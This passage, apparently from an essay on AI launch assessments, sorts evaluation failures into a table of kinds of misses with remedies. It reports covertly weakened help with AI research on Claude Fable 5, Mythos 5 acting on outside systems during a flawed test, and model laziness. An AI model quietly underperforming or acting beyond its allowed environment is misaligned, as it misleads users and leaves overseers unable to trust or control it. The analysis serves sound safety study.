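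Hiding a restriction can damage a company's reputation more than the restriction itself. Anthropic secretly limited how well Claude Fable 5 could help with AI research, and in June 2026 researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic then abandoned the hidden limits. Users can go elsewhere after an open refusal, but they may waste days on an answer they don't know was deliberately weakened, and once they find out, they will doubt later answers too.

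Fear of over-correcting can also cause a failure. Anthropic left the alignment exercises out of Mythos 5 partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. It now thinks the exercises did not particularly cause the laziness.

### Sorting the misses

These failures need different remedies, depending on where the assessment went wrong.

| Kind of miss | Examples | What might have helped |
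|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Gemini's historical pictures; hacking exercises with no solution; whether the contractors' filters were on | People outside the team looking for missing cases |
| Tested badly | The GPT-4o user trial, which measured what people liked | A measure that training had not used |
| Noticed but overruled | Testers' unease about GPT-4o; the weaker alignment results of Mythos 5 | A rule, set in advance, for when doubts delay a launch |
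| Approved | Meta's rules on children | Reviewers from outside the company |
| Caused by testing | The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI | Isolation, clear limits and live monitoring |

Some cases belong in several rows. Mythos 5 acted on outside systems because a test was badly built, but Anthropic had also accepted a slightly worse alignment score and had never tried that kind of exercise before. A company that names only one cause will probably choose the easiest one to fix, as Anthropic did in July when it emphasised the open internet connection.

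Better tests would mainly help with the first two rows. When a company notices a fault and launches anyway, it usually has a reasonable argument, because most vague doubts come to nothing and most small differences in scores are noise. OpenAI could not delay every update that felt slightly off to someone, but it could have recorded these doubts and later checked how often they were right, so that it knew how much weight to give the next one.

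Testing can also cause harm. Outside testers can find faults that a developer has missed, but they also add another environment that someone can misconfigure, often with a model whose filters are off. AISI's test exposed outside developers to the kind of dangerous behaviour that AISI exists to find before the public encounters it.
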